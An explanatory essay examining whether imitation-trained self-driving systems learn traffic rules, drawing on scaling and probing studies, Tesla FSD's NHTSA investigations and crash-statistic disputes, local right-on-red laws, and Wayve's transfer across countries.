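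Simulation can also supply situations that no one recorded. *DriveZero* (2026) added simulated data of unusual situations and scored 95.3 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. It also used reinforcement learning, so the result isn't evidence that imitation alone can surpass the human score.

### The curse of rarity

Targeted collection works only if there are examples to collect. No one knows how often an officer waves traffic through a red light, but suppose it happens once in every 5,000 hours of driving. On average, NVIDIA's largest dataset would contain between one and two examples, Li Auto's would contain 6 and Waymo's would contain 89. Recording 643 examples, the number Li Auto had of cars joining a main road before it added more, would take about 3.2 million hours, seven times the size of Waymo's dataset. Even 643 examples were clearly too few for the Li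 Auto model, since its error fell quickly when it got more.

In *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue that the events that matter most for safety are so rare that most driving data contains very little information about them, a problem they call the "curse of rarity." Even a huge dataset can therefore give a learning algorithm only a noisy estimate of what to do.

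A standard statistical result explains the noise. If an event makes up a share p of all situations, a random sample of n situations contains about np examples of it, and an estimate of the event's frequency typically has a relative error of about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10 per cent takes about 100 examples, which requires a sample of 100,000 situations if the event occurs once in 1,000, or 100 million if it occurs once in a million.

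Training has a similar problem, because a network usually adjusts its weights after each small batch of examples. Joining a main road made up one in 3,100 examples in Li Auto's data. At that rate, about 85 per cent of batches of 512 will contain no example of it. For a situation that makes up one in a million examples, the figure is 99.95 per cent. Almost every adjustment is then based on other situations, and some may undo what the network learned from the last rare example.

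Once a car has learned to handle common situations, its remaining failures are in rare ones, and each takes more driving to find.

This problem largely doesn't affect ordinary red lights, because they are so common in city driving. It affects the situations in the new-form, context and exception tests, such as an officer's raised hand or a traffic light on the back of a truck. Engineers can search their recordings for situations like these, but only for ones they have thought of. The car may need to understand the rule precisely in a situation that no one anticipated.

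Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. They suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to be trained on many examples to cover the less common kinds.

### Combining familiar situations

A model would need fewer rare examples if it could combine skills it had learned separately. Zheng and colleagues tested this ability by removing two of their 23 types of situation from the training data. One was steering around an obstacle on a motorway, and the other was waiting to turn. The remaining data included fast driving, steering around obstacles at low speed, turning, and queuing at red lights.

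When trained on 50,000 demonstrations, the model made larger errors in the two situations missing from its training data than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the difference was much smaller, and the model did better at avoiding motorway obstacles than in the comparable situations. The researchers conclude that with enough data, a model learns to combine familiar elements in new ways.

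This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that scale will produce an understanding of rules. A system that could recombine its experience freely wouldn't need to see every possible junction. The researchers also filtered the test scenes so that none fitted any of the other types.

But waiting to turn combines two actions that don't conflict, since the car stays in the queue and then turns when the queue moves. In the exception test, the officer's directions conflict with the red light. A model could learn about each from separate examples and have no information about which takes priority.

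The test was also open-loop and gave the planner the state of the light. It shows that the model can predict a sensible path in an unfamiliar combination, but not that the model would stop for a red light it had to identify for itself.

### What more data changed inside the models

A model's score could improve because it has learned more about traffic or only because it has found better shortcuts. In June 2026, Jeon, Kim and colleagues, in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked inside models trained on different amounts of data to find out which. Versions of their main imitation model learned from 100 to 80,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public dataset. They also studied a model trained by reinforcement learning and an existing traffic-prediction model called SMART.

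The imitation model left the road in 35 per cent of unfamiliar test drives when trained on 100 scenes, and in 7 per cent when trained on 10,000. Over the same range, the share of drives with a collision fell from 18 to 7 per cent. Neither figure changed much as the training set grew further, to 80,000 scenes.

The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares. As in the Othello experiments, they used linear probes on the model's internal activity, here to predict which square each vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. As a baseline, they fitted the same kind of probe to the model's raw input. The probes on internal activity did better, and their advantage at predicting other vehicles one second ahead more than tripled between 100 and 10,000 scenes but didn't grow after that.

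With more data, the imitation model got better at ignoring vehicles that would be far away. It also represented its own future path fairly well. But its predictions of other vehicles stayed poor, scoring below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Among nearby vehicles, it didn't consistently give more weight to those coming closer than to those moving away.

This weakness mattered before collisions, when the probes showed a clear sign of attention to the other vehicle only in the last second, usually too late to avoid a crash. If the model had anticipated the crash, the probes should have shown that attention growing several seconds earlier.

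The researchers also removed all other vehicles from the simulation. The models then left the road more often and made less progress, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. More training data reduced the problem without eliminating it. The models had apparently come to rely on other cars, perhaps because nearly all the training scenes contained some.

To test whether better predictions would improve planning, the researchers edited the models' internal representations of other vehicles. Some edits made it appear that another vehicle would cross the car's path, and others corrected a wrong prediction. The imitation model's plan, as read by a probe, changed appropriately in 36 of 59 cases. The model was good at changing its route but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have. So the model uses its predictions of other vehicles, and improving them would probably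 make it a better planner.

More data may still help despite the plateau. The imitation model had only 1.4 million parameters, and 80,000 nine-second scenes amount to just 200 hours. Waymo's models, which were up to 84 times larger, kept improving with scale. The results also varied considerably between training runs, which makes the exact point where improvement stopped hard to identify.

The study can't show whether more data gives a model a better representation of a red light, because Jeon and colleagues had to leave out every scene with traffic lights, which their simulator couldn't handle. Removing these scenes and those with overpasses cut the dataset from more than 400,000 scenes to about 90,000. Stop signs remained among the inputs, but the researchers probed only for where vehicles would go.

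## Tesla's Full Self-Driving and drivers who break the rules

More driving data can only make an imitation-trained system drive more like the people it copies, and those people break some traffic rules every day. The law requires a full stop at a stop sign, for example, but many drivers slow to walking pace, look both ways and roll through.

This matters especially for Tesla because it can collect recordings from millions of customers' cars. It sells those customers a system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is a separate, older and less sophisticated system meant for motorways.

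### What is known about FSD's training

In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the company's self-driving technology as a "generalized AI solution" that didn't need high-precision maps of each area. By his account, cameras and AI should be enough for the software to drive anywhere. This claim about the system's abilities doesn't establish whether FSD is a single end-to-end driving model, or how much of its training is imitation rather than, say, reinforcement learning.

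In a 2025 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, also had to ask how FSD perceives and responds to traffic signals, what part maps play, and what happens when the map and the cameras disagree.

Reuters (2026), which interviewed nine former data labelers and a former self-driving engineer, gives the most detailed public account of the work behind FSD. Hundreds of labelers in a Utah office watch video from cars using FSD, mark examples of good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. New projects often began after a news story or social media post showed FSD making a mistake. The former employees saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, and Reuters didn't see the videos, so their accounts are better evidence of how Tesla organises the work than of how often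 FSD fails, which they can't establish.

They don't show how the labels affect training. Tesla could remove a clip of bad driving from the examples the network copies, train the network to avoid driving that way, or only show the clip to an engineer.

Before Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it spent months filming the traffic lights and road signs in the service area, and labelers annotated the video. One former employee said Tesla had kept the area small so it could train the software on particular manoeuvres on particular streets. If so, good driving in Austin is weak evidence that the software has learned traffic rules in general, because it may have been trained on those same junctions.

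### Copying a rolling stop

Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 approaches to stop signs, the driver stops completely in 200 and rolls through in the other 800, slowing only to 2 metres per second.

A policy trained with a squared loss to predict a single lowest speed minimises its error by predicting the drivers' average, 1.6 metres per second. It then breaks the law at every stop sign, although a fifth of the drivers stopped. A policy that outputs several candidate paths with probabilities can describe the drivers more accurately, assigning 80 per cent to rolling through and 20 per cent to stopping. But if the car always takes the most probable path, it still rolls through every time. A policy trained by imitation can therefore break a rule more often than the drivers it learned from.

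More recordings of the same drivers make this worse, if anything, because they only strengthen the evidence that most drivers roll. The standard error of the estimated share who roll is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of approaches. If p is 0.8, the error is 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 approaches and 0.04 for a million.

This fault differs from causal confusion, which rare cases in the recordings can expose. A model that rolls through a stop sign is matching the recorded drivers. Open-loop evaluation would even penalise a model for stopping completely, as the law requires, because it would fall behind the recorded path of a driver who didn't.

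Recordings can also make a bad habit look harmless. A reader commenting on an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI describes a slip lane where only about half of drivers stop at the stop sign. The reader explains that pedestrians and cyclists there have learned to be very wary, so drivers who roll through seldom find out that it is dangerous. This is one person's impression of one junction, but the explanation applies more widely. A recording of such a junction would show many rolling stops and hardly any accidents, with nothing to indicate that the caution of pedestrians and cyclists was the reason.

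### Choosing which stops to copy

Engineers can change the target by choosing which drivers to imitate. How they choose matters, because people are much more likely to stop completely when something is coming. Suppose that 160 of the 1,000 approaches had crossing traffic and 840 had none:

| Junction | Full stops | Rolling stops | Share stopping fully | Share if each full stop counts ten times | Share if rolling stops are removed |
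|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing traffic | 150 | 10 | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| No crossing traffic | 50 | 790 | 6% | 39% | 100% |
| All approaches | 200 | 800 | 20% | 71% | 100% |

Giving full stops ten times the weight raises them to 71 per cent of the total, but rolling is still the more probable action at a junction with no crossing traffic. A car that takes the most probable path will therefore stop for traffic and roll through everywhere else, having learned the rule for giving way instead of the rule for stopping. Removing every rolling stop does work in this example, but it leaves only 50 of the original 1,000 recordings to show what to do at an empty junction.

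To remove the rolling stops from the training data, someone has to define them, perhaps as any approach in which the car's speed never reached zero before the line, and that definition amounts to the traffic rule. The network still learns by imitation, but a person who knew the rule chose what it would imitate, like the parents in Sellars's example. A car trained this way might stop at every stop sign, which would show that the selection worked but wouldn't be evidence that a network can discover the rule from ordinary driving.

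Each rule that drivers often break, such as the speed limit, needs its own selection of training data. Five of the former labelers told Reuters that clips of FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One said that cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 miles per hour after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Imitation may have little to do with those cases, since a company can decide to let its cars drive faster than the law allows.

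### The case for learning from ordinary drivers

Stop signs are an unusually favourable example for critics of imitation because the rule is so easy to write down. Rules for most everyday driving are harder to write. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane on a street with a solid centre line. A programmer could write "never cross a solid line" and add an exception for blocked lanes. That exception needs its own conditions for oncoming traffic, for a van about to move off, and for a queue that only looks like a row of parked vehicles. Ordinary drivers make this judgement easily, although few of them could state the rule they are using. Recordings of their driving contain thousands of such decisions, and a network can learn from them without anyone stating the rule.

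The size of Tesla's fleet strengthens this argument. If an officer waves traffic through a red light once every 5,000 hours of driving, as supposed earlier, a million Teslas each driven an hour a day would encounter about 200 such officers daily. Tesla would still have to find those moments and retrieve the video, but the curse of rarity is much less severe for a company with this many cars.

An Understanding AI article from before the Austin launch argues that all this observation is less useful than it seems, because watching an expert is a poor substitute for practice with correction. It cites an experiment in which Stéphane Ross, the lead author of the DAgger paper, trained a program to play the racing game SuperTuxKart. Trained on recordings alone, the program crashed as often after a million frames as after a few thousand. When Ross took turns at the controls and corrected its mistakes,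 it drove almost flawlessly by the third lap.

Tesla's customers supply corrections when they take over because they don't like what FSD is doing, but it is hard to tell why they took over, and the corrections get harder to find as FSD improves. Understanding AI gives the example of customers who switch FSD off once every 10 miles for reasons unrelated to safety, such as needing a toilet. If FSD makes a mistake every mile, about 90 per cent of takeovers are corrections. If it improves to one mistake every 1,000 miles, 99 per cent of takeovers have nothing to do with a mistake. Waymo's professional safety drivers, by contrast, take notes each time they intervene. Nervous customers also switch FSD off before a difficult place such as a construction site, which leaves Tesla with a recording of the human driver but no record of what FSD would have done.

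Learning from takeovers can even make FSD less likely to follow a traffic rule. If FSD makes a full stop at an empty junction and an impatient customer presses the accelerator, the recording looks like a correction. Tesla would have to recognise that the customer was wrong.

A developer can still reasonably use data to teach a car judgement, such as how to get round a delivery van, while overruling habits for which people are bad models, such as how they stop at stop signs. The recordings don't indicate which habits to copy, though, so someone has to decide using the traffic code or a separate measure of safety.

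### Ten times safer, or seven, or three

Tesla's leaders point to crash statistics as evidence that FSD works. In July 2025 the company's finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than one without it. Tesla revised its method that November and now claims on its website that FSD is seven times safer than the average human driver. It has also presented its own safety statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026).

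Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method for the earlier Reuters investigation, and ten of them called the results misleading marketing. The largest problem is that Tesla counts its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compares them with crashes of all makes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many crashes that require towing are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the ten-times calculation using airbag crashes for both groups and got about three times. If the same correction applies to the newer claim, it falls from seven times to a little over two.

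Benedetti warned that even the corrected figure doesn't mean FSD is three times safer, because the comparison has other flaws. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so the Teslas have more modern safety equipment. FSD does most of its driving on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on or had been switched off in the five seconds before, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. And a person supervises FSD throughout, so the statistics measure the driver and FSD together.

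US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made many of these criticisms in a letter to NHTSA, published by Markey's office (2026). They added that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla. These objections show that Tesla hasn't established its claim, but not that supervised FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

Even a perfect crash record would be poor evidence that a car obeys traffic rules. A car could roll through every stop sign in a quiet suburb for years without hitting anything, as many people do. The senators asked NHTSA to make companies report traffic violations as well as crashes. Its general reporting order doesn't currently require them to report violations.

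### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

NHTSA began to examine FSD's violations directly on 7 October 2025, when it opened an investigation numbered PE25012. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. None was fatal. The incidents fall mainly into these groups:

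| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Manufacturer's crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or misreading the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

(Some complaints describe more than one of these.)

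In all six red-light crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction against the light and collided with other traffic. Four of the crashes caused injuries. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem at that junction.

By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. In *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Ott compares the 62 complaints with the original 58 incidents, but only 44 of those incidents came from complaints. Ott reports Tesla's general defence, which is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. That bears on who is responsible for a violation, but not on whether the software knows what a red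 light requires. NHTSA's main concern is whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that an attentive driver has no time to prevent the violation, which isn't quite a question about what the software knows either.

The investigation has moved slowly. Tesla first had until 19 January 2026 to answer NHTSA's questions. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla said that its search for words describing traffic violations had returned many unrelated records, and that its staff still had 8,313 records to read at about 300 a day. After that, Tesla expected to analyse about ten incidents a week. Electrek (2026) reported a second extension, to 9 March, for data including video and crash recordings. In a later memo, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to complete its accounts of the crashes.

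PE25012, NHTSA's review of red-light and wrong-lane incidents, still appears to be open, and the agency could eventually seek a recall. In October 2026, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* listed it among Tesla's continuing regulatory problems.

A separate NHTSA investigation covers how FSD performs when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A car that has learned the traffic rules can still hit a vehicle it fails to detect, so these crashes shouldn't count as evidence about whether FSD has learned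 to obey red lights.

### Railway crossings and school zones

PE25012 also covers railway crossings. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that Blumenthal and other senators urged NHTSA in September 2025 to investigate how FSD behaves at them, citing a growing number of near-collisions. In its December letter, NHTSA included violations of signals, signs and markings at crossings in its definition of the alleged defect, and asked Tesla to identify every incident at a crossing. The former labelers told Reuters that Tesla had started a project on railway crossings after news reports that FSD was failing to stop at them.

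At railway crossings, the problem for imitation learning is probably too few examples rather than bad ones. Most drivers stop for flashing lights and a lowered barrier, but usually no train is coming and they drive straight over. If the signals were active on one approach in 200, a policy that never stopped would still make the right choice 99.5 per cent of the time. Extra recordings of drivers stopping at closed crossings could therefore help a great deal, as extra examples of merging did in the Li Auto study. They may be enough on their own, whereas at stop signs an engineer has to overrule the drivers.

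The lower speed limit in a school zone usually applies only at certain times, so a driver has to know whether it is in force as well as read the sign, and some drivers ignore it anyway. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four alleged incidents and no crashes. The petitioner submitted three links to video footage as evidence.

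The petition concerns about 1,000 Robotaxis (Model Y and Cybercab vehicles running an automated driving system), not the supervised FSD in customers' cars. NHTSA opened a file on 9 October to decide whether the allegation justifies a formal investigation, and La Opinión reports that the decision is due by 21 January 2027. Even if the cars did speed, the videos alone may not show whether the system failed to detect the sign, got the time of day wrong or had learned to keep up with other traffic.

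### Why incident reports can't identify the cause

The same difficulty affects the reports about red lights and stop signs. In July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and killed the driver of another car. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, which listed the car's driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". But Tesla had redacted parts of the report, and it is unclear from Lambert's headline whether the system was FSD or Autopilot. If it was Autopilot, the crash isn't evidence about FSD. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe more cases with the same ambiguity.

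Sometimes the driver's word is the only evidence that FSD was on. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators hadn't independently confirmed his account.

Complaints are also a skewed sample of violations. A customer may well report her car for running a red light, but if she always rolls through stop signs herself, she is unlikely to complain when FSD does it too. Customers are therefore least likely to report the violations that FSD is most likely to have copied from them. The 58 incidents don't give a rate either, because the opening document doesn't include the distance driven with FSD on. NHTSA asked Tesla for that figure in December.

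NHTSA believes that in at least some of the incidents, FSD was on and the car stopped at a red light, then set off before the light changed. Several causes could produce this behaviour, and they would look the same to an onlooker. FSD may have misread the light, or taken a green light for another lane as its own. It may have followed a car that was moving off. It may also have learned a habit of stopping and then going, which is correct at a stop sign and, in much of the United States, for a right turn on red.

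NHTSA's letter asks for evidence that would separate some of them. For each crash, Tesla had to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with what FSD perceived, whether that conflicted with the map, what it planned and what the driver did. Such a timeline could narrow down the cause:

| What the timeline shows | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|
| FSD classified the red light as green | Perception |
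| FSD detected the red light but linked it to another lane | Perception or the map |
| FSD classified the light correctly but planned to go | Planning, and possibly training |
| FSD planned to stop, but the car moved off | The driver or the car's controls |

The third row would be the most relevant to whether FSD has learned the rule. However, in an end-to-end model, the part that reports the state of the light may be separate from the part that chooses the path, so a correct label on the driver's screen, like a successful probe, wouldn't show that the model used that information to choose the path.

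To find out, Tesla could run the intervention test on its own recordings. It could replay the seconds before a violation, change only the light, and see whether the planned path changed, then restore the light and remove the car ahead. If the plan responded to the other car and not to the light, FSD would be relying on the wrong cue. If the plan changed only when the light was larger or clearer, perception would be the likelier cause. NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide, by 13 April 2026, all its tests relating to the violations and every software change it made in response. The details of the fix at Joppa would be especially informative, because correcting the map of one junction would not change whatever FSD has learned about red lights.

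## The same signal in another country

A driver in Joppa, Maryland, may turn right at a red light after a full stop. In New York City she usually has to wait for green, and in Germany she may turn only if there is a green-arrow sign beside the light. The red light looks much the same in all three places. If its meaning depends on a law that isn't in the picture, a model that receives only the picture can't interpret the light correctly everywhere, however many recordings it learns from.

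### Right turns on red

According to SlashGear's *Turning Right On Red Can Get You A Ticket*, all 50 American states let drivers turn right on red after a full stop unless a sign forbids it, but some cities restrict the turn. New York's law, in the State Senate's *Traffic-control signal indications*, requires drivers to stop and then give way to pedestrians and other traffic. The law doesn't extend this general permission to cities with a million or more people, and New York City is the only one that large in the state. Signs permit the turn in some places there, and Bay News 9 reported on them in *More than 300 New York City streets allow right on red* (2019).

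Germany's traffic regulations, published by the federal justice ministry, require drivers to stop at red. After stopping, a driver in the right-hand lane may turn right if there is a sign with a green arrow on a black background beside the red light. But if the green arrow is a light, the driver can follow it without stopping first, according to Kaiserslautern American's *GACO Corner*, a guide for Americans living in Germany.

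| Place | Red light with no sign | Red light with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Yonkers, New York | May turn right after stopping | A sign can forbid the turn |
| The Bronx, New York City | Must wait | A sign can allow the turn after stopping |
| Germany | Must wait | A green-arrow sign allows the turn after stopping |

Yonkers borders the Bronx, so two junctions a short walk apart can look alike and have opposite rules.

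### What a model learns from pooled recordings

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 moments when a car has stopped at a red light, the driver wants to turn right, the way is clear and there is no sign. In 700 of them the law allows the turn, and drivers take it 90 per cent of the time. The other 300 come from New York City and Germany, where all the drivers wait. If nothing in the images shows the location, the best a model can learn is that drivers turn 63 per cent of the time. A car that always takes the most probable path will then turn everywhere, including where it's illegal. If the 700 and 300 were swapped, the figure would be 27 per cent, and the car would wait everywhere.

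The mix of recordings therefore determines which law the car follows, and as with rolling stops, adding more recordings in the same proportions doesn't help. This problem is worse than the one at the junction where the light and the car ahead always agreed. A correct policy existed for that junction, though the data couldn't identify it, whereas no policy with these inputs is correct in both places, because a function can't give two outputs for the same input.

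A car that always waits stays within the law without learning any of the local rules, because these laws permit the turn but don't require it. Drivers behind it may object, though. One driver complained to Bay News 9 about people at a signed junction who "just sit here".

Real images usually contain hints about the place, such as number plates, road markings and the language on signs. A large network could probably learn to distinguish Germany from the United States from these, without anyone labelling the recordings. The hints that distinguish Yonkers from the Bronx are much weaker, and they create another opportunity for causal confusion. A network that recognised New York City by its yellow taxis might turn illegally on a street with no taxis.

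Engineers can instead add the car's location to the input, but how much that helps depends on its form:

| Added input | What the model can learn from recordings | What happens in a city with no recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Map coordinates | Where drivers turned and where they waited | It guesses from the nearest recordings, perhaps across a border |
| Name of the city or country | The habits of drivers in each named place | The new name carries no information |
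| The local rule, such as "no turn on red without a sign" | What drivers do under each rule | It can follow the rule if someone has looked it up |

Supplying the rule itself helps the car most but leaves the least for imitation to learn, because someone else has already worked out what the law requires, as with the shaded lanes in ChauffeurNet's drawing. This approach is also the easiest to adapt when the law changes. New York State allows New York City to legalise turns on red by passing a local law. If the city did so, the lights would look the same, but old recordings of drivers waiting would be a poor guide to what was allowed. An engineer could update the rule in a minute, whereas a model that had only coordinates or a city's name would need new recordings.

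Defenders of imitation learning can fairly reply that people can't see the law either. They learn it from a handbook, a friend or a fine, and even locals make mistakes. One driver at a signed New York junction told Bay News 9 that they hadn't known the turn was allowed. Similarly, a car that turns illegally on red in the Bronx may have correctly learned the rule for Yonkers. The law's absence from camera images proves that those images aren't a sufficient input, but not that a network with the right input couldn't learn the rule.

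### Wayve's move from Britain to America

The leading evidence that learned driving transfers quickly comes from Wayve, a London company founded in 2017 that builds end-to-end driving models and doesn't use high-definition maps. The figures are the company's own. Wayve began testing in the United States in late 2024 with a model that had learned to drive in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left and drivers can't turn on an ordinary red light.

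EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model performed worse in America at first, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving. Another 400 hours brought a fortyfold improvement and made its performance comparable to that in Britain. Collecting all 500 hours took eight weeks. James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, more cautiously describes the final performance as approaching the British level.

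Neither account specifies the measure behind these multiples. It's also unclear whether the fortyfold gain is relative to the first American drives or to the version trained on 100 hours, in which case the total gain would be two hundredfold. A large multiple is hard to interpret without a starting point. If a car needed help every kilometre, a fortyfold improvement would still leave it needing help every 40 kilometres, too often for it to drive unsupervised.

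Still, 500 hours is very little data, about a sixteenth of the largest dataset in NVIDIA's scaling study. If the model really came close to its British level, most of what it had learned in Britain must have carried over. That is plausible, because most of driving, such as keeping a safe distance and not hitting pedestrians, is the same in both countries.

Five hundred hours of American recordings could also contain many examples of a common local rule. If a driver gets one chance an hour to turn right on red, the model would have about 500 examples to learn from. But if an officer waves traffic through a red light once in every 5,000 hours, as supposed earlier, the recordings have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one case.

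Wayve also tested specific American behaviours, including right turns on red, four-way stops and merging onto freeways from short ramps. According to EV Magazine, the company ran these tests off the road, and pass rates rose significantly as the American training data grew from 10 to 500 hours. These results are more relevant to traffic rules than the overall multiples. The model would have learned from British drivers to wait at red, so it seems to have picked up an American exception from a few weeks of recordings.

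Wayve then took a model trained on British and American data to Germany, without training it on any German driving. It reportedly performed three times as well as the first version had in America. But by then the model had learned to drive on the right, and German roads may have been easier for it. We also can't tell from this one figure what the car did at red lights. A model that had learned from American drivers to turn right on red would break German law by doing the same at a light without a green-arrow sign.

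Pooling data seems to help with driving in general. James reports that training on data from Britain, America and Germany improved performance in every region more than training on local data alone. This is compatible with the invented example above, because recordings from one country can improve a car's steering in another while teaching it the wrong rule for a red light. An average over all driving would mostly reflect the steering.

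Wayve has since taken one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it, according to its post *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025). The company had no earlier data from 14 per cent of the cities (about 13) and only sparse data from other companies for another 47 per cent. The post reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving but gives no rate of mistakes or interventions. In Japan, the system drove on its first day and doubled its score on an internal measure within a month, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025).

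A new city also does not necessarily have new traffic rules. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says the company's system has driven in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan without tuning for each city. But it adds that the training data came from over 70 countries. Munich, for example, has the same national traffic law as Stuttgart, so a model trained on driving in Stuttgart has already been exposed to that law.

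In Shirouzu's *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, said end-to-end models should be faster to develop and deploy, but he wouldn't call either approach safer. The technology chief of Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system, called it the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions. That matters for local law because Nissan can't simply look up which rule the model follows at a red light in Japan.

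### Full Self-Driving in China

Tesla entered China with a great deal of driving data, but very little of it came from Chinese roads. A month before the release, Elon Musk explained that Beijing wouldn't let Tesla send training video out of the country and that the American government wouldn't let it train its system inside China. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying Tesla was using internet videos of Chinese streets instead. Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025) adds that Tesla couldn't train on data from its 2 million cars there.

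Internet videos are a poor substitute for recordings from Tesla's own cars. They can help a network recognise Chinese signs and road markings, but they don't include data on the driver's steering and braking, which engineers would have to estimate from how the picture moves.

Tesla released the software on 25 February 2025. Two days later, Electrek reported that drivers were being fined while using it, in an article that also appeared as Newsio's *Tesla drivers are racking up fines using FSD in China* (2025). Musk had already warned about bus lanes, which other drivers may use only at certain hours. Zhang (2025) points out in *Tesla Rolls Out Full Self-Driving System in China* that the rules also vary by city.

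A bus lane's hours may be on a sign that the car can see, unlike the ban on turning right in the Bronx. The system then has to read the sign and check whether the current time falls within those hours. Imitation could teach it that drivers avoid the lane at rush hour, but it would need many recordings from that street to learn the exact minute when the lane opens. A map could store the hours of every lane, though, and Tesla had a mapping deal with the Chinese company Baidu.

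Complaints continued, and after almost a year Internet Info Agency (2026) found opinion sharply divided. Some owners praised the system for driving like a human, while others shared tickets for straddling lanes, entering bicycle lanes and running red lights.

A ticket is better evidence of a violation than a driver's complaint, because the authorities issued it. But like the American complaints, the tickets don't show how often violations happen, or that a lack of Chinese data caused them. A car shouldn't go straight through a red light in any country, and NHTSA is investigating the same fault in America, where Tesla has plenty of local recordings. The bus-lane problem fits Musk's explanation much better.

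### Approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026 the Netherlands became the first European country to approve Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, had tested the system for more than 18 months on a test track and on public roads, according to CBS News' *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands*. The RDW concluded that correct use of the system improves road safety.

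This is stronger evidence than Tesla's own claims, because a regulator ran tests over a long period. But like Tesla's crash statistics, the conclusion covers the car and an attentive driver together. CBS News gives no separate results for traffic lights or other signals.

We also can't learn much about the American software from the approval. Origo's *Európában is engedélyezték a Tesla felügyelt önvezető szoftverének alkalmazását* (2026) reports the RDW's statement that European requirements are stricter and that the two versions aren't directly comparable.

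The approval became controversial in June because of the disputed safety statistics Tesla had given the RDW. The RDW denied that the data were misleading (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*), and the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). In October, Schröder (2026, *Tesla FSD in Europa*) described internal emails about Tesla's pressure on the RDW during the review and said that a vote on EU-wide approval could come in December.

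Tesla's European software could exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent until a change in November reduced the margin to 10 per cent. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla requested the reduction and the RDW agreed. Where the limit is 50 kilometres per hour, the maximum falls from 75 to 55. Like the speed limit that engineers could have imposed on ChauffeurNet, the cap works whatever the network has learned, which shows that some rule-following depends little on learning.

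### Letting a language model read the law

A traffic code contains the rules that recordings leave out, so another approach is to have a language model read it. *LLaDA*, the system in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (2024), takes a description in words of the scene, anything unexpected about it, and the driver's or car's original plan. It returns a new plan meant to comply with local law. In a driverless car, another program would turn the new plan into a path.

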